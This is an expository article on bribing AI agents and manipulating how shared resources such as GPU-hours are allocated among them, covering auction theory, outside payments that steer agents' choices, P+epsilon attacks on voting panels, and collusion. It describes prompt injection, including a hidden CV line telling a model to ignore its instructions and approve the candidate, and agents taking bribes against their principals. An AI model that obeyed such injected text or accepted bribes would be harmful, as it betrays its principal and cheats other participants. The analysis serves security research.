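# Bribery of AI agents and manipulation of how resources are allocated among them

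## Agents, allocation rules and the attacker's options

An AI agent is a program, now usually one that runs on a language model, that acts for a person or organisation, called its principal. Agents working for different principals often draw on the same limited supply of computing time, paid tasks or money, so an allocation rule has to determine who gets what. An attacker who wants a different division can offer an agent a bribe, meaning a payment or other benefit for acting against its principal or the rules. The attacker can also submit false information to the allocation process, participate under several names, influence the agents that make choices, or run down those agents' budgets.

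Computing time is the easiest of these resources to price. *Athanor* (2026) describes a system in which agents carry out research on training language models, and reports the cost of one four-day campaign. The agents' jobs held graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation) for a combined 3,086 hours. At $3.49 per GPU-hour, that came to about $10,800. Running the language models that directed the work accounted for only 9% of the total cost. The jobs took up 93% of the available hours, so a second group that wanted the same chips would have had to wait or outbid the first.

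### A shared pool of GPU-hours

Suppose that three research groups share one pool of GPUs, and that each has its own agent to plan jobs and ask for time. Tonight the pool has a single block of 100 GPU-hours left. Getting the block is worth 300 dollars to the principal of agent A, 240 to the principal of agent B and 150 to the principal of agent C. (At *Athanor*'s price a block like it would cost 349 dollars elsewhere, so none of them would rather buy outside.)

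The pool needs a mechanism, which is a rule that determines an allocation and payments from the participants' reports. A report is whatever a participant submits to the mechanism, true or not. In an auction, the report is a bid. In a pool that charges nothing, agents might instead report how many hours each job needs, and the block would be divided in proportion to those numbers. Every agent would then have a reason to exaggerate, because a larger number brings a larger share.

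Proposals for real systems look much like this. Large providers of language models mostly sell faster service in two or three fixed price tiers. In *Inference Auctions*, Harris, Prasad and colleagues (2026) replace the tiers with bids for a place in the queue. Compared with an ordering that ignored bids, their auction raised the total value users got by 12 to 18.6% when the values of requests were independent, and by up to 100% when they were not. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose giving every user the same amount of artificial money, here called credits, and letting the users' agents bid with it for computing power and priority slots. The aim is for no user to prefer another's purchases and leftover credits to their own. They concede that a more capable agent may still bid more cleverly with the same credits.

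### Why the truth is the best bid

In the standard theory, an agent $i$ that wins a block worth $v_i$ and pays $p_i$ has utility $v_i - p_i$, and an agent that loses and pays nothing has utility zero. The value $v_i$ is the principal's, and the theory assumes that the agent pursues it.

In a second-price (Vickrey) auction, all bids are sealed, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If all three agents bid their true values, A wins and pays 240, for a utility of 60. The table shows what happens when one agent bids untruthfully while the other two bid their true values.

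| Agent (true value) | Bid | Result | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (300) | 300, the truth | wins, pays 240 | 60 |
| A (300) | 1,000 | wins, pays 240 | 60 |
| A (300) | 200 | loses to B | 0 |
| B (240) | 240, the truth | loses to A | 0 |
| B (240) | 320 | wins, pays 300 | −60 |
| C (150) | 150, the truth | loses to A | 0 |
| C (150) | 320 | wins, pays 300 | −150 |

None of the false bids in the table helps the agent that makes it. Goldner (2023), in *Mechanism Design Basics*, proves that this holds in general. An agent has value $v$, and the highest bid among the others is $m$. Whatever the agent bids, it either loses and gets 0 or wins at price $m$ and gets $v - m$. If $v$ is below $m$, losing is better, and a truthful bid loses. If $v$ is at least $m$, winning is at least as good as losing, and a truthful bid wins. The agent therefore doesn't need to know anything about its rivals to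 choose its best bid.

A dominant strategy is a choice that is at least as good as any other whatever the other participants do, and sometimes better. A mechanism is strategyproof if no participant, acting alone, can gain by misreporting. The second-price auction is strategyproof, but the ordinary first-price auction, in which winners pay their own bids, is not. If A bid its true value of 300 for a block in a first-price auction, it would pay 300 and gain nothing, so it would do better to guess B's bid and offer a dollar more. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026), in which language-model agents bid for work, relies on this theory. In its second-price auctions, it fixes every bid at the agent's own estimate of value, so the agent cannot bid lower.

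The VCG mechanism (for Vickrey, Clarke and Groves) carries the same idea over to several blocks and to agents that want packages. It chooses the allocation $x^*$ with the highest total reported value, and charges each agent the loss it causes the others:

$$p_i = \max_{x} \sum_{j \neq i} \hat v_j(x) \; - \; \sum_{j \neq i} \hat v_j(x^*)$$

Here $\hat v_j(x)$ is the value that agent $j$ reports for its part of allocation $x$. The first sum is the highest total reported value the other agents could get if $i$'s report were ignored, and the second is the total they actually get. Suppose the pool has two blocks and A's job now needs both, so A values the pair at 500 and a single block at 0. B and C still want one block each, which they value at 240 and 150. A gets both blocks because 500 exceeds B and C's combined 390. B and C would have had 390 without A and now get nothing, so A pays 390 and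 keeps a utility of 110.

In *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, Ausubel and Milgrom give the full proof that truthful reporting is a dominant strategy here. Agent $i$ cannot change the first sum, because it contains only the others' reports. The rest of $i$'s utility is its own true value for $x^*$ plus the others' reported values for $x^*$. The mechanism maximises this total if $i$ reports truthfully, but may not if $i$ lies.

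The guarantee holds only for one auction at a time and for participants who value a dollar saved as much as a dollar gained. An agent with a fixed monthly budget can bid truthfully every night and run out in the second week, so Harris and colleagues add an automatic bidder that scales bids up or down as the agent spends its budget. Credits weaken the guarantee further, because a credit that can't be spent outside the pool is worth only what it will buy there later. The guarantee also covers only a participant acting alone. Ausubel and Milgrom point out that under VCG, losing bidders can profit by colluding and a single bidder can profit by posing as several.

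### What an attacker can change

The argument for truthful bidding assumes that the payoffs and the list of participants are fixed, and that agents compare outcomes sensibly and still have something to spend. An attacker can try to change any of these conditions.

| What the attacker changes | Example in the GPU pool |
|---|---|
| An agent's payoffs | An outsider offers A's principal 70 dollars if A stays out tonight: a bribe |
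| The reports | B claims to need 80 hours for a job that takes 40 |
| The number of participants | C enters as three agents that appear unrelated: false identities |
| The way an agent chooses | A seller of spare hours words its listing to suit the habits of the model that will read it |
| The amount an agent spends | A rival sends A long, useless documents, and A burns through its budget reading them |

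In the first row, the auction's rules do not change. Bidding 300 still earns A a utility of 60, but staying out now earns 70 instead of 0, so the truthful bid is no longer the best choice. Strategyproofness addresses only the second row, and only when an agent misreports without help.

Security researchers have arrived at much the same list. Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, proposes a field devoted to threats that agents' interactions create or worsen, including free-riding, the monopolising of resources, and coalitions that come to dominate voting or allocation. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the security of agents that buy and sell, covers false identities, manipulated negotiation and collusion. It argues that collusion is harder to spot among language-model agents because they can arrange it in ordinary prose, whereas older trading programs needed an explicit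 protocol. *Loyal Agents* (2026) addresses the fourth row, studying messages from an opposing party that shift a delegated agent's decisions against its own principal.

A real attack can span more than one row. *SYLVA* (2026), a design for open markets in which agents sell services, addresses the risk of a compromised gateway that routes tasks to sellers and secretly raises the scores of those who pay it kickbacks. The kickback changes the gateway's payoffs, and the raised score then changes which seller gets the work. The design also addresses rings of accounts that call one another and post five-star ratings.

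The security view also drops auction theory's assumption that bidders want to make a profit. A saboteur may accept a loss of 150 dollars tonight, as C does in the last row of the bidding table, to keep A's job from running.

### Bribery and prompt injection

Much of the existing work on attacking language-model agents concerns prompt injection, which is easy to confuse with bribery because both can arrive as a message. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score a CV. The candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model does so. David C attributes this to the lack of any internal boundary between instructions and data in a language model. The model predicts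 the next token, a unit of text, from everything that came before, so he thinks nobody may ever fully fix the vulnerability.

An attacker can use the same trick in the GPU pool by hiding an instruction to bid zero in dataset documentation that agent A reads. If A complies, its principal forgoes 60 dollars and gets nothing in return. The payoffs haven't changed, but A has stopped pursuing them. A bribe instead leaves the instructions in place and changes which action serves them best. An agent instructed to do well for its principal is following its instructions when it takes 70 dollars instead of the 60 it would have earned.

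Bribes and injected commands need different defences. A perfect filter between instructions and data would stop the hidden line but let the 70-dollar offer through, because the offer is data, and it is true. A penalty of more than 10 dollars for withdrawing would make taking the bribe a net loss, but it would not deter an agent that an injected command has taken over, because that agent is no longer weighing gains and losses.

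In practice the two can be hard to tell apart. An offer reaches a language model as text, and a model might act on "bid zero and your principal gets 70 dollars" because of the 70 dollars or because of the words "bid zero". One way to tell is to keep the wording and vary the sum. If an offer of 5 dollars works as well as one of 70, the model is probably not acting because of the money.

### What a bribe can be to a language model

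Economists study delegation as a principal-agent problem. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) argue in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* that systems in which one agent delegates subtasks to others should be treated the same way. The principal, who delegates, cannot see everything the agent knows (hidden information) or does (hidden action). If their goals also differ, the result falls short of what the principal wanted, and this shortfall is called the agency loss.

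Their example is a gold mine that yields 2,000 dollars if the miner finds gold and 500 if not. The miner finds gold with probability 2/3 by working hard and 1/3 by idling, and the owner cannot watch. On a fixed wage the miner idles, so the owner can expect 1,000 dollars at most. A bonus of 100 dollars, paid only for finding gold, gets the miner to work hard and raises the owner's expected profit to about 1,433 dollars. But the bonus makes hard work worth only about 33 dollars more to the miner than idling, before the cost of the effort. An outsider can therefore outbid the owner by offering the miner more than that to idle, however much the gold is worth.

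*Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) applies the same reasoning to agents that bill by the amount of computation. The client cannot see which model did the work or how much effort went into it, and payment by the token gives the agent little incentive to make this unseen effort.

Unlike a miner, who can spend the bonus, a language model may own nothing. A bribe to it could still take several forms.

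The bribe could be a benefit to the agent's principal, as in the 70-dollar offer. *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (Wang, 2026) describes an experiment in which the hint of a job goes to the human auditor the model works for. The agent's loyalty to its principal does not protect against such a bribe and may make things worse, because the people who lose are the other bidders, the owner of the pool or, in an audit, whoever relies on the accounts.

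The agent's payoff could also be a higher score on whatever objective it has been given. An agent told to finish as many training runs as possible might bid zero tonight in exchange for 200 free GPU-hours next week, whether or not its principal would approve. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal analysis, holds that incentives work on an agent whenever they help or hinder its goals and the agent learns of them, even if nobody trained it to respond to them. On that view, ownership doesn't matter. Rauba and colleagues go further, saying that utility maximisation may describe language-model agents better than it describes people, since developers train them to optimise an objective. That is a large step, because a model's training objective differs from the payoffs in tonight's auction.

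A bribe can also consist only of words, such as a promised tip that no one will pay and the model could not receive. Such a message imitates an offer to a person, and it may work on a model trained on human writing without changing any payoff. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) does not count this as an incentive. Under its definition, the principal must be able to set an incentive and the agent must be able to observe it. The incentive must also depend on verified results and change the agent's options or payoff, as extra computation or wider permissions do. In 240 runs with two models on 60 tasks, talk of incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on success, while giving the agents more resources raised success on the hardest tasks from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. (The paper is inconsistent about its evidence, and states in one place that all its empirical claims come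 from a simulation.) Even taken at face value, the result is weak evidence about bribes, because the promise of a tip cannot make a model solve a problem beyond its ability, whereas a bribed agent needs no skill to bid zero.

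## Outside payments that change what agents choose

The 70-dollar offer to agent A's principal bought one action from one agent at full price. An outsider can often do better by promising payments that depend on what all the agents do, because a well-chosen promise changes everyone's choices and then never has to be paid. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2004), in *K-Implementation*, worked out how much an outsider can achieve this way. Their outsider can only make such promises, and cannot change the rules, forbid an action or charge anyone money. The same mathematics applies whether the outsider is a network manager trying to relieve congestion or someone serving only their own interests.

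### Two agents and two servers

In their example, two agents each choose between a fast server and a slow one. An agent alone on the fast server gets a payoff of 6, and an agent alone on the slow one gets 4. Sharing halves the speed, so two agents on the fast server get 3 each and two on the slow one get 2 each.

Each agent wants to use a different server from the other. The game therefore has two Nash equilibria, combinations of choices in which no agent can gain by changing only its own choice. Agent 1 has the fast server in one equilibrium, and agent 2 has it in the other. The rules favour neither equilibrium, and if both agents try for the fast server, they get 3 each.

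Now an outsider promises agent 1 a payment of 10 if both use the fast server, and promises agent 2 a payment of 10 if both use the slow one. Agent 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Agent 2 on fast | Agent 2 on slow |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 on fast | 3 + 10 = 13, 3 | 6, 4 |
| Agent 1 on slow | 4, 6 | 2, 2 + 10 = 12 |

Agent 1 does better on the fast server whatever agent 2 does (13 against 4, or 6 against 2). Agent 2 likewise does better on the slow one (4 against 3, or 12 against 6). So agent 1 takes the fast server, agent 2 takes the slow one, and the outsider owes nothing.

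The promises of 10 are larger than they need to be. Promising 1 to agent 1 and 4 to agent 2 would already make the same choices dominant. Monderer and Tennenholtz warn that agents may collude to collect oversized promises. With the promises of 10, two agents that both use the fast server earn 16 between them instead of 10, and the outsider has to pay. With promises of 1 and 4, the most they could earn by sharing a server is 8, so they have no reason to collude. A breakdown that pushes both agents onto one server could also trigger a payment. If a second outsider wants a different outcome, each outsider's best promise depends on what the other promises.

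### The price of an outcome

An action is dominated if another action is at least as good for the agent whatever the other agents do, and better in some cases. The theory assumes only that agents avoid dominated actions. Suppose the agents add the promised payments to their payoffs. The promises are a *k-implementation* of a target set of action combinations if every combination of undominated actions is in the target and none of these combinations requires the payer to pay more than $k$ in total.

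For a single target outcome $z$, the lowest possible $k$ is

$$k(z) = \sum_{i} \max_{x_i} \big( U_i(x_i, z_{-i}) - U_i(z_i, z_{-i}) \big)$$

Here $U_i(z_i, z_{-i})$ is agent $i$'s payoff when everyone plays the target, and $U_i(x_i, z_{-i})$ is its payoff if it alone switches to $x_i$. The price is the sum of the most each agent could gain by being the only one to deviate from the target.

In the proof, the payer promises money only for target actions, since paying an agent for any other action is a waste. To make an agent's target action dominant, the promise must cover whatever the agent could gain from another action, for every combination of choices by the others. Once every agent's target action is dominant, they all play it, and the payer owes only what it promised for that one combination. Its promises for the other combinations can be as large as it likes, because those combinations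 never happen.

An outsider can therefore secure any equilibrium for nothing, because no agent can gain by being the only one to leave it, so every term in the sum is zero. If an outcome is not an equilibrium, at least one agent would gain by leaving, and the payer has to cover that gain with real money.

A saboteur who wants both agents on the fast server has to pay them 2 in total, because each would gain 1 by moving to the slow one. This cuts their combined server earnings by 4, from 10 to 6. Getting both onto the slow server costs 8 and cuts those earnings by 6. The price depends on how much the agents would gain by switching servers, not on how much the crowding reduces their combined earnings.

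In the GPU auction, keeping A out costs 60 dollars, which is what A gives up by bidding zero while B and C bid truthfully. At exactly 60 dollars A is indifferent, so a real briber would add a little. An outsider who wants C to get the block has to keep both A and B out. C's bid of 150 dollars is then the only one left, so A could gain 150 dollars by coming back and B could gain 90. The outsider therefore has to pay 240 dollars in total.

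Those sums are easy to work out because the payoffs are simple. *Implementation-Based Incentive Design for Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand and Transit Systems* (Li, Zhang and Zardini, 2026) applies the formula to a city that wants a robotaxi company and a transit operator to follow a socially preferred plan. The payment is the sum of what each would gain by deviating from the plan, but finding each gain means solving a large optimisation problem, over fares and vehicle routes for the robotaxi company and over train frequencies for the transit operator. A briber facing complicated agents has the same problem, although a briber with money to spare can overpay instead.

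Computing the price is harder still when the payer would accept any of several outcomes. In *Game Implementation*, Chen, Haydn and colleagues (2022) prove that deciding whether a set of outcomes is affordable is NP-hard (no known method solves every large case quickly), even with two players and a budget of zero. They also note errors in Monderer and Tennenholtz's hardness proof and in their algorithm for a related problem. The NP-hardness result gives a pool little protection, because an attacker usually wants one particular outcome, and the formula is enough to compute the price of that.

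### What the payer can see and the agents believe

The theory assumes that the payer can observe which actions the agents chose and that the agents trust the payer to keep its promises. The server example depends on the second assumption, because the promise of 10 has an effect only if agent 1 believes it.

An agent's private information limits what behavior an outsider can buy. Suppose an outsider wants an agent to act one way when its job is urgent and another way when it is not, and only the agent knows whether the job is urgent. The outsider sees the action but not the reason for it, so it has to offer the same payments in both cases. In one of Monderer and Tennenholtz's examples, no payments can work, because the payment for the first action would have to exceed the payment for the second by at least 7 in one case and fall short of it by at least 1 in the other.

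An outsider can change how agents bid in a VCG auction at no cost, even though bidders' values are private here too. Suppose the pool has four blocks, and the outsider wants agents to bid only for the first two, the last two or all four. It promises each agent a sum larger than any possible bid, payable if that agent bids only for these bundles and some other agent does not. Bidding only for these bundles is then a dominant strategy, provided the auction never gives an agent blocks that add nothing to its reported value. If all agents do so, the outsider pays nothing.

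Monderer and Tennenholtz are interested in such restricted bids because they require less communication. A saboteur could use the same promise to waste computing time, since an agent that needs one block has to bid for two. Strategyproofness doesn't prevent this, because the promise changes the payoffs, as the 70-dollar bribe did.

### A panel that votes with the majority

Blockchain developers reached the same idea from the attacker's side. A blockchain is a shared record kept by many computers that no single party controls, and its security depends on what those computers' owners find profitable. A history of one such project, published by the Ethereum Foundation (2016), traces its "bribing attacker model" to an offhand remark about the participants in 2014: "I can just bribe them to do it". In its example, moving the players of a prisoner's dilemma away from the equilibrium costs the briber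 6. The formula predicts a cost above zero because a prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium. In a game with several, the briber may pay nothing.

*The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes such a case and credits the idea to Andrew Miller. The attack targets a panel whose members vote on a fact that can't be checked automatically. Each member who votes with the majority gets a reward $P$, and the others get nothing. If all members expect the rest to vote truthfully, each can earn the reward by doing the same.

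Suppose the GPU pool uses a panel of nine agents to decide whether a job delivered what its owner claimed, and pays each agent 10 dollars for voting with the majority. The job failed, so the honest vote is "no". A briber promises 11 dollars to everyone who votes "yes", payable only if "no" wins. One member's payoffs are then:

| How the other eight vote | This member votes no | This member votes yes |
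|---|---|---|
| Five or more vote no | 10 | 11, from the briber |
| Four vote no, four vote yes | 10 | 10 |
| Five or more vote yes | 0 | 10 |

Voting yes is never worse and usually better, so it is a dominant strategy. If all nine see this, they all vote yes, the panel pays its usual rewards for a false verdict, and the briber pays nothing. The $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) in the name is the extra dollar.

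Members don't have to believe the attack will work. A member who is sure that the other eight will vote honestly still earns a dollar more by voting yes, because the briber has taken on the risk of failure. The attack is k-implementation. A unanimous false verdict was already an equilibrium under the panel's own rules, since nobody gains by being the only honest voter, so the briber can bring it about without paying anything.

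Buterin points out that Bitcoin has the same structure. Miners, who compete to extend the record, at that time earned 25 bitcoins per block, but only if their version of the record won. An attacker could make a rival version the better bet by promising 25.01 bitcoins to everyone who worked on it if it lost. *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff* (Buterin, 2015) applies the same reasoning to consensus systems more widely. Many of them hold up against attackers below a certain size, but an attacker big enough to succeed pays nothing. Bitcoin has nonetheless survived, and Buterin suggests that enough miners may be altruistic to leave an attacker unsure of success and therefore at risk of having to pay.

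### Smart contracts as guarantees

An anonymous briber's promise to pay is hard to trust. If the attack on the panel fails by five votes to four, the briber owes 44 dollars to four people who cannot sue. A smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out when a stated condition is met, removes the need for trust. The briber locks 44 dollars in the contract in advance. Anyone can read the code and the balance, and the briber cannot withdraw the money unless the code allows it. If the votes are also on the blockchain, the contract can read them, which satisfies the other assumption too.

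A pilot run by Kleros, a project that runs online juries with paid members, provides some evidence that the guarantee matters. In the pilot, Doges on Trial, jurors ruled on whether submitted images showed a "doge", the dog from an internet meme. Some submitters wrote an offer into the image itself, promising a share of their winnings to jurors who voted for them. These offers won few votes, and one such image lost by three votes to none. Kleros finds this unsurprising, because jurors had only the submitter's word that they would be paid. Other attackers launched P + epsilon attacks on the same pilot, using smart contracts that guaranteed the payment.

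Vote-buying contracts also exist for larger targets. *Trustless Consensus Manipulation Through Bribing Contracts* describes one for Ethereum, where validators vote on which version of the record is valid. The contract pays validators to vote for the briber's version until those votes outweigh the honest ones. The briber might do this to take profits that an honest block had earned, or to influence the random numbers the system relies on.

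### Deposits, secrecy and refusal

The simplest reply to P + epsilon is to make losing votes expensive. Buterin describes a scheme, due to Paul Sztorc, in which voters put down large deposits and the minority loses more the closer the vote is, up to the whole deposit when the split is nearly even. With deposits of 500 dollars on the nine-member panel, a yes-voter who loses five to four forfeits the 500 dollars and misses the 10-dollar reward. The briber must now promise each yes-voter more than 510 dollars, and needs about 2,044 dollars in the contract instead of 44. Deposits therefore raise the capital an attacker must show, but the attacker still pays nothing if the attack works. And once members expect yes to win, honest voters are the ones who lose their deposits.

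Under another proposal, each round of voting decides who deserved a reward in the previous round, so a briber would have to corrupt every future round as well. Buterin finds two weaknesses. First, if the briber actually pays to corrupt one distant round, members expect that round to be corrupt, and that expectation carries back, round by round, to the present. Second, because people discount future money, the deposit the briber needs is very large but finite, so plain deposits achieve the same result more simply.

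Secret voting is meant to stop the briber from seeing how members voted. *Cryptoeconomics in Kleros* mentions a penalty for jurors who reveal their votes early, which makes it harder to prove a vote to a buyer while voting is still open. That does little against P + epsilon, because the briber pays after the votes become public, so the votes would have to stay secret permanently. Even then, the panel's own payments would reveal them. If "no" won and a member received nothing, that member voted "yes". A member who can prove its vote will also willingly do so for 11 dollars. Secrecy is therefore useful only if it also covers the rewards and leaves members unable to prove how they voted.

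Members could also coordinate against the briber. Suppose five of the nine agree to vote no and four to vote yes. The truth wins, the five earn 10 dollars each, and the four collect 11 each from the briber. The panel makes 94 dollars, more than the 90 it would get from any unanimous vote. But the agreement is hard to maintain. With six voting no and three voting yes, any of the six gains a dollar by switching. At exactly five to four, a no-voter gets 10 whether it switches or not, but if another no-voter switches, staying put earns nothing, so a member that suspects this has a reason to switch too. Buterin considers a version in which members vote at random with agreed probabilities, and rejects it for a similar reason: if a member gains by slightly raising its chance of voting for the bribed side, it gains more by voting for that side every time. *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars* is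 more hopeful that the plain game has some resistance of its own, though it describes the proposed extensions as probably better.

A community can also refuse to accept an attack after it succeeds, by splitting off from the corrupted system and cancelling the attacker's stake in the new copy. *Cryptoeconomics in Kleros* raises this option but notes that the attacker still decides disputes under contracts made before the split.

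Another defence is to pay members in a token that loses value if the panel becomes known as corrupt. Suppose each of the nine holds 100 dollars' worth and a false verdict would halve its value, so that together they stand to lose 450 dollars. One member's vote changes the verdict only when the other eight are evenly split. If a member puts the chance of that at 5%, voting for the false verdict costs it only 2.50 dollars in expectation. Newman makes this argument about miners in *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks*. An earlier bound set the cost of bribing miners at what they expect to lose if the attack succeeds. Newman shows that the true cost can be much lower when power is spread over many small miners, because each one barely affects the result and others bear most of the damage.

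### Decisions based on several recommenders

Panels like this are vulnerable because their rewards depend only on how the other members vote. If the truth eventually comes out, the mechanism can reward accuracy instead. *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (Wüthrich, York and Parkes, 2023) studies a decision-maker who asks several recommenders how likely an event is, acts on their answers, and pays them once it knows whether the event happened. The payment follows a strictly proper scoring rule, so a recommender with no other interests earns the most, on average, by reporting exactly what it believes.

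In the paper's running example, a city spends 30 million dollars on flood barriers, plus up to 100 million more in proportion to the average probability of a severe flood that recommenders report. A construction company earns 5% of what the city spends and can offer recommenders a share of the spending.

If the recommenders had stakes of their own, no budget would be enough to keep them entirely honest. Under a scoring rule, the loss from exaggerating grows with the square of the exaggeration, while the benefit grows in direct proportion to it, so a small enough exaggeration always leaves them better off. But a briber has to fund the recommenders' stakes itself, and a mechanism can make that unprofitable.

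The condition involves three quantities. The budget $\beta$ is what the mechanism can spend on paying recommenders. The briber's stake $v$ is what it earns per dollar of the decision. The sensitivity $\nabla_f$ measures how strongly the decision $f$ responds to reports: it is the number of recommenders, times the most that any one of them can swing the decision, times the steepest effect of a small change in one report. With a payment rule that puts the strongest incentives where the decision is most sensitive, every recommender reports truthfully if

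$$\frac{\beta}{v} \;\ge\; \frac{6\,\nabla_f}{\min f}$$

When the inequality holds, the bribe costs at least as much as it brings in. Wüthrich and colleagues show that if the briber gives away a total share $c$ of the decision, the decision moves by at most $6c\nabla_f/\beta$, so the briber gains at most $v$ times that. But the briber owes the share $c$ on the entire decision, including the 30 million dollars that the city would have spent anyway. They also prove that every mechanism fails for some beliefs below a lower threshold, which uses the same three quantities but a different measure of sensitivity.

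In the city's case, $\nabla_f$ is at most $100^2/n$ for $n$ recommenders, and a total budget of $100/n$ million dollars is sufficient. That is an unreasonable 100 million dollars for one recommender, but 5 million for twenty and 1 million for a hundred.

So adding recommenders makes the city's decision cheaper to protect, whereas adding miners made an attack cheaper in Newman's analysis. The results differ because a bribed miner mainly loses its small share of the damage from a successful attack, while a recommender loses part of its own score whenever it misreports, whether or not the decision changes much.

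The guarantee covers only bribes that are a share of the amount decided. Suppose twenty recommenders advise on a budget of 5 million dollars, and all believe the chance of a flood is 50%. The company wants one of them to report 100%, which would raise spending by 2.5 million dollars and the company's profit by 125,000 dollars. To get that report by offering a share of the spending, the company would have to pay about 690,000 dollars, which is more than it would gain. But the exaggeration lowers the recommender's expected score by only about 10,400 dollars. If the company can see individual reports, it can offer 11,000 dollars for a report of 100% and still gain about 114,000 dollars. Keeping the individual reports secret would help, and the city could still publish its decision.

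Many allocation rules have a further weakness, which is that a tiny change in one report can change who wins. This can happen when a pool gives a whole block to the agent with the highest score and the top scores are nearly tied. Sensitivity is then unlimited, so no finite budget meets the condition. The pool could instead give each agent a chance of winning that rises gradually with its score, but the block would then sometimes go to an agent with a lower score.

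### Agents that learn from reward

The agents discussed so far read a promise, believe it and work out their best reply. Many programs instead try actions, see what they earn, and shift towards those that have earned more. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) examines whether payments can steer such agents too, and how much that costs.

The only assumption about the agents is that they are no-regret learners, meaning that their average regret per round shrinks towards zero. An agent's regret is the difference between what it earned over $T$ rounds and what it would have earned by always playing the best single strategy in hindsight. Many standard learning algorithms have this property, with total regret growing roughly like $\sqrt{T}$.

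A promised payment that never falls due only makes the target at least as good as the alternatives, so a learning agent can still settle on an alternative that ties with it. The payer therefore adds a small bonus $\alpha$. With ordinary payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, an agent that plays its part of the target gets $\alpha$ if everyone else does too, and $1 + \alpha$ if somebody else does not. The extra 1 covers anything the agent could have gained by deviating too. Playing the target is then better by at least $\alpha$ in every round, whatever the others do.

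An agent that keeps missing the target piles up regret of at least $\alpha$ each time, so it cannot miss often. Take two agents, each with a total regret of at most 1,000 over a million rounds. The choice of bonus works out like this:

| Bonus $\alpha$ | Share of rounds an agent can miss, at most | Average payment to each agent, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1% | 0.11 |
| 0.03 | about 3% | about 0.06 |
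| 0.01 | 10% | 0.11 |

A large bonus costs the payer money every round, but a small one leaves the agents wandering for longer, and the payer has to compensate each of them while the other wanders. The best bonus is somewhere in between, and it gets smaller as the game gets longer.

The average payment per round shrinks in proportion to $T^{-1/4}$, while the total grows in proportion to $T^{3/4}$. In the example, the total for each agent is at most about 63,000 over a million rounds. Over a hundred million rounds, the average drops from 0.06 to 0.02, but the total rises to about 2 million. No fixed budget is enough for a game of unlimited length. Zhang and colleagues prove this with two agents stuck in the wrong equilibrium of a coordination game. The agents can keep playing it except in rounds when the payer has made leaving worth more than half a unit. A budget of $B$ runs out after at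 most $2B$ such rounds, and the regret from ignoring finitely many offers averages out to zero in the long run.

The average payment falls this way only when the target is an equilibrium of the original game. Keeping A out of the GPU auction is not an equilibrium, so the briber must pay about 60 dollars every night, or 1,800 dollars over a month of identical auctions, and the nightly payment does not fall as A learns.

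Steering gets harder when a game has several moves and the payer sees only the moves that agents made, not what they would have done in other situations. Zhang and colleagues construct a game in which each of $n$ players can take a safe payoff or try for a larger one that requires everyone to cooperate. While all of them play safe, the payer wants to reward a player for trying, without having to keep paying that reward forever once everyone cooperates. The only situation in which the payer can do this comes up so rarely that the reward has to grow in proportion to $n$, so no fixed cap on single payments works for every game. If the cap may grow with the length of play, steering is possible again, but slower. Halving the bound on the average payment then takes 256 times as many rounds, instead of 16 times as many.

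The experimental results look better than these bounds. Zhang and colleagues tested their method on benchmark games, including a small version of poker, with players that used a standard regret-minimising algorithm. In most of the games, payments capped at 8 or less were enough to bring the players to the exact target in a finite number of rounds. These players updated their strategies after every round. A language-model agent whose weights stay fixed between auctions does something similar only if it records what its past choices earned and acts on that record.

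## Bribes between participants in an auction or allocation

A rival bidder often has more reason than an outsider to pay a bribe, because it gains directly when someone else holds back. Suppose a pool sells a GPU slot in a second-price auction, and only agents A and B want it. Agent A values the slot at 10 dollars and agent B values it at 8. Before the auction, A offers B 3 dollars to bid zero.

| | Both bid truthfully | A pays B 3 to bid zero |
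|---|---|---|
| A's gain | 10 − 8 = 2 | 10 − 0 − 3 = 7 |
| B's gain | 0 | 3 |
| Pool's revenue | 8 | 0 |

A gets the slot either way, and the pair's extra 8 dollars comes entirely out of the pool's revenue. B gives up nothing by bidding zero, since it would have lost anyway, so any bribe between 0 and 8 dollars leaves both agents better off. The auction is still strategyproof, because neither agent could have gained by misreporting alone.

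Bidders who aren't part of a bribe limit the damage it does. In the earlier auction with values of 300, 240 and 150 dollars, paying B to stay out lowers A's price by only 90 dollars, from 240 to 150, because C is still bidding. *Collusion-Resistant Auction Design using Side Information* (Kudva, Dowling and Aswani, 2025) studies VCG auctions of several identical items in which some bidders collude. If all values come independently from the same distribution, adding one honest bidder per colluder is enough to bring the expected total value back to what an efficient auction would have achieved with the original bidders. Collusion therefore seriously harms efficiency only when the colluding group is large, although a much smaller group can reduce the seller's revenue.

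### What a bribe-proof rule has to rule out

Schummer (2000), in *Manipulation through Bribes*, asks which allocation rules leave no room for such deals. An agent's type $\theta_i$ is its true valuation of the possible outcomes. Let $U_i(\theta_i')$ and $U_j(\theta_i')$ be the true payoffs of agents $i$ and $j$, including any money the rule gives or takes, when $i$ reports $\theta_i'$ and everybody else's report stays fixed. Agent $j$ can profitably bribe agent $i$ with a sum $b$ if

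$$U_i(\theta_i') + b > U_i(\theta_i)$$

$$U_j(\theta_i') - b > U_j(\theta_i)$$

A rule is bribe-proof if no combination of types, agents, false report and bribe satisfies both inequalities. Setting $i = j$ and $b = 0$ turns them into the condition for a profitable lie by one agent, so every bribe-proof rule is also strategyproof. For the GPU slot, $i$ is B and the false report is zero, so the inequalities become $0 + b > 0$ and $10 - b > 2$. Any $b$ strictly between 0 and 8 satisfies both.

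Adding the two inequalities shows that a suitable bribe exists whenever one agent's false report raises the pair's combined payoff. The definition covers only deals between two agents in which only the bribed agent lies. Allowing larger groups or joint lies would give colluders more options, so a rule that fails Schummer's test also fails these stricter tests.

### Why so few rules pass

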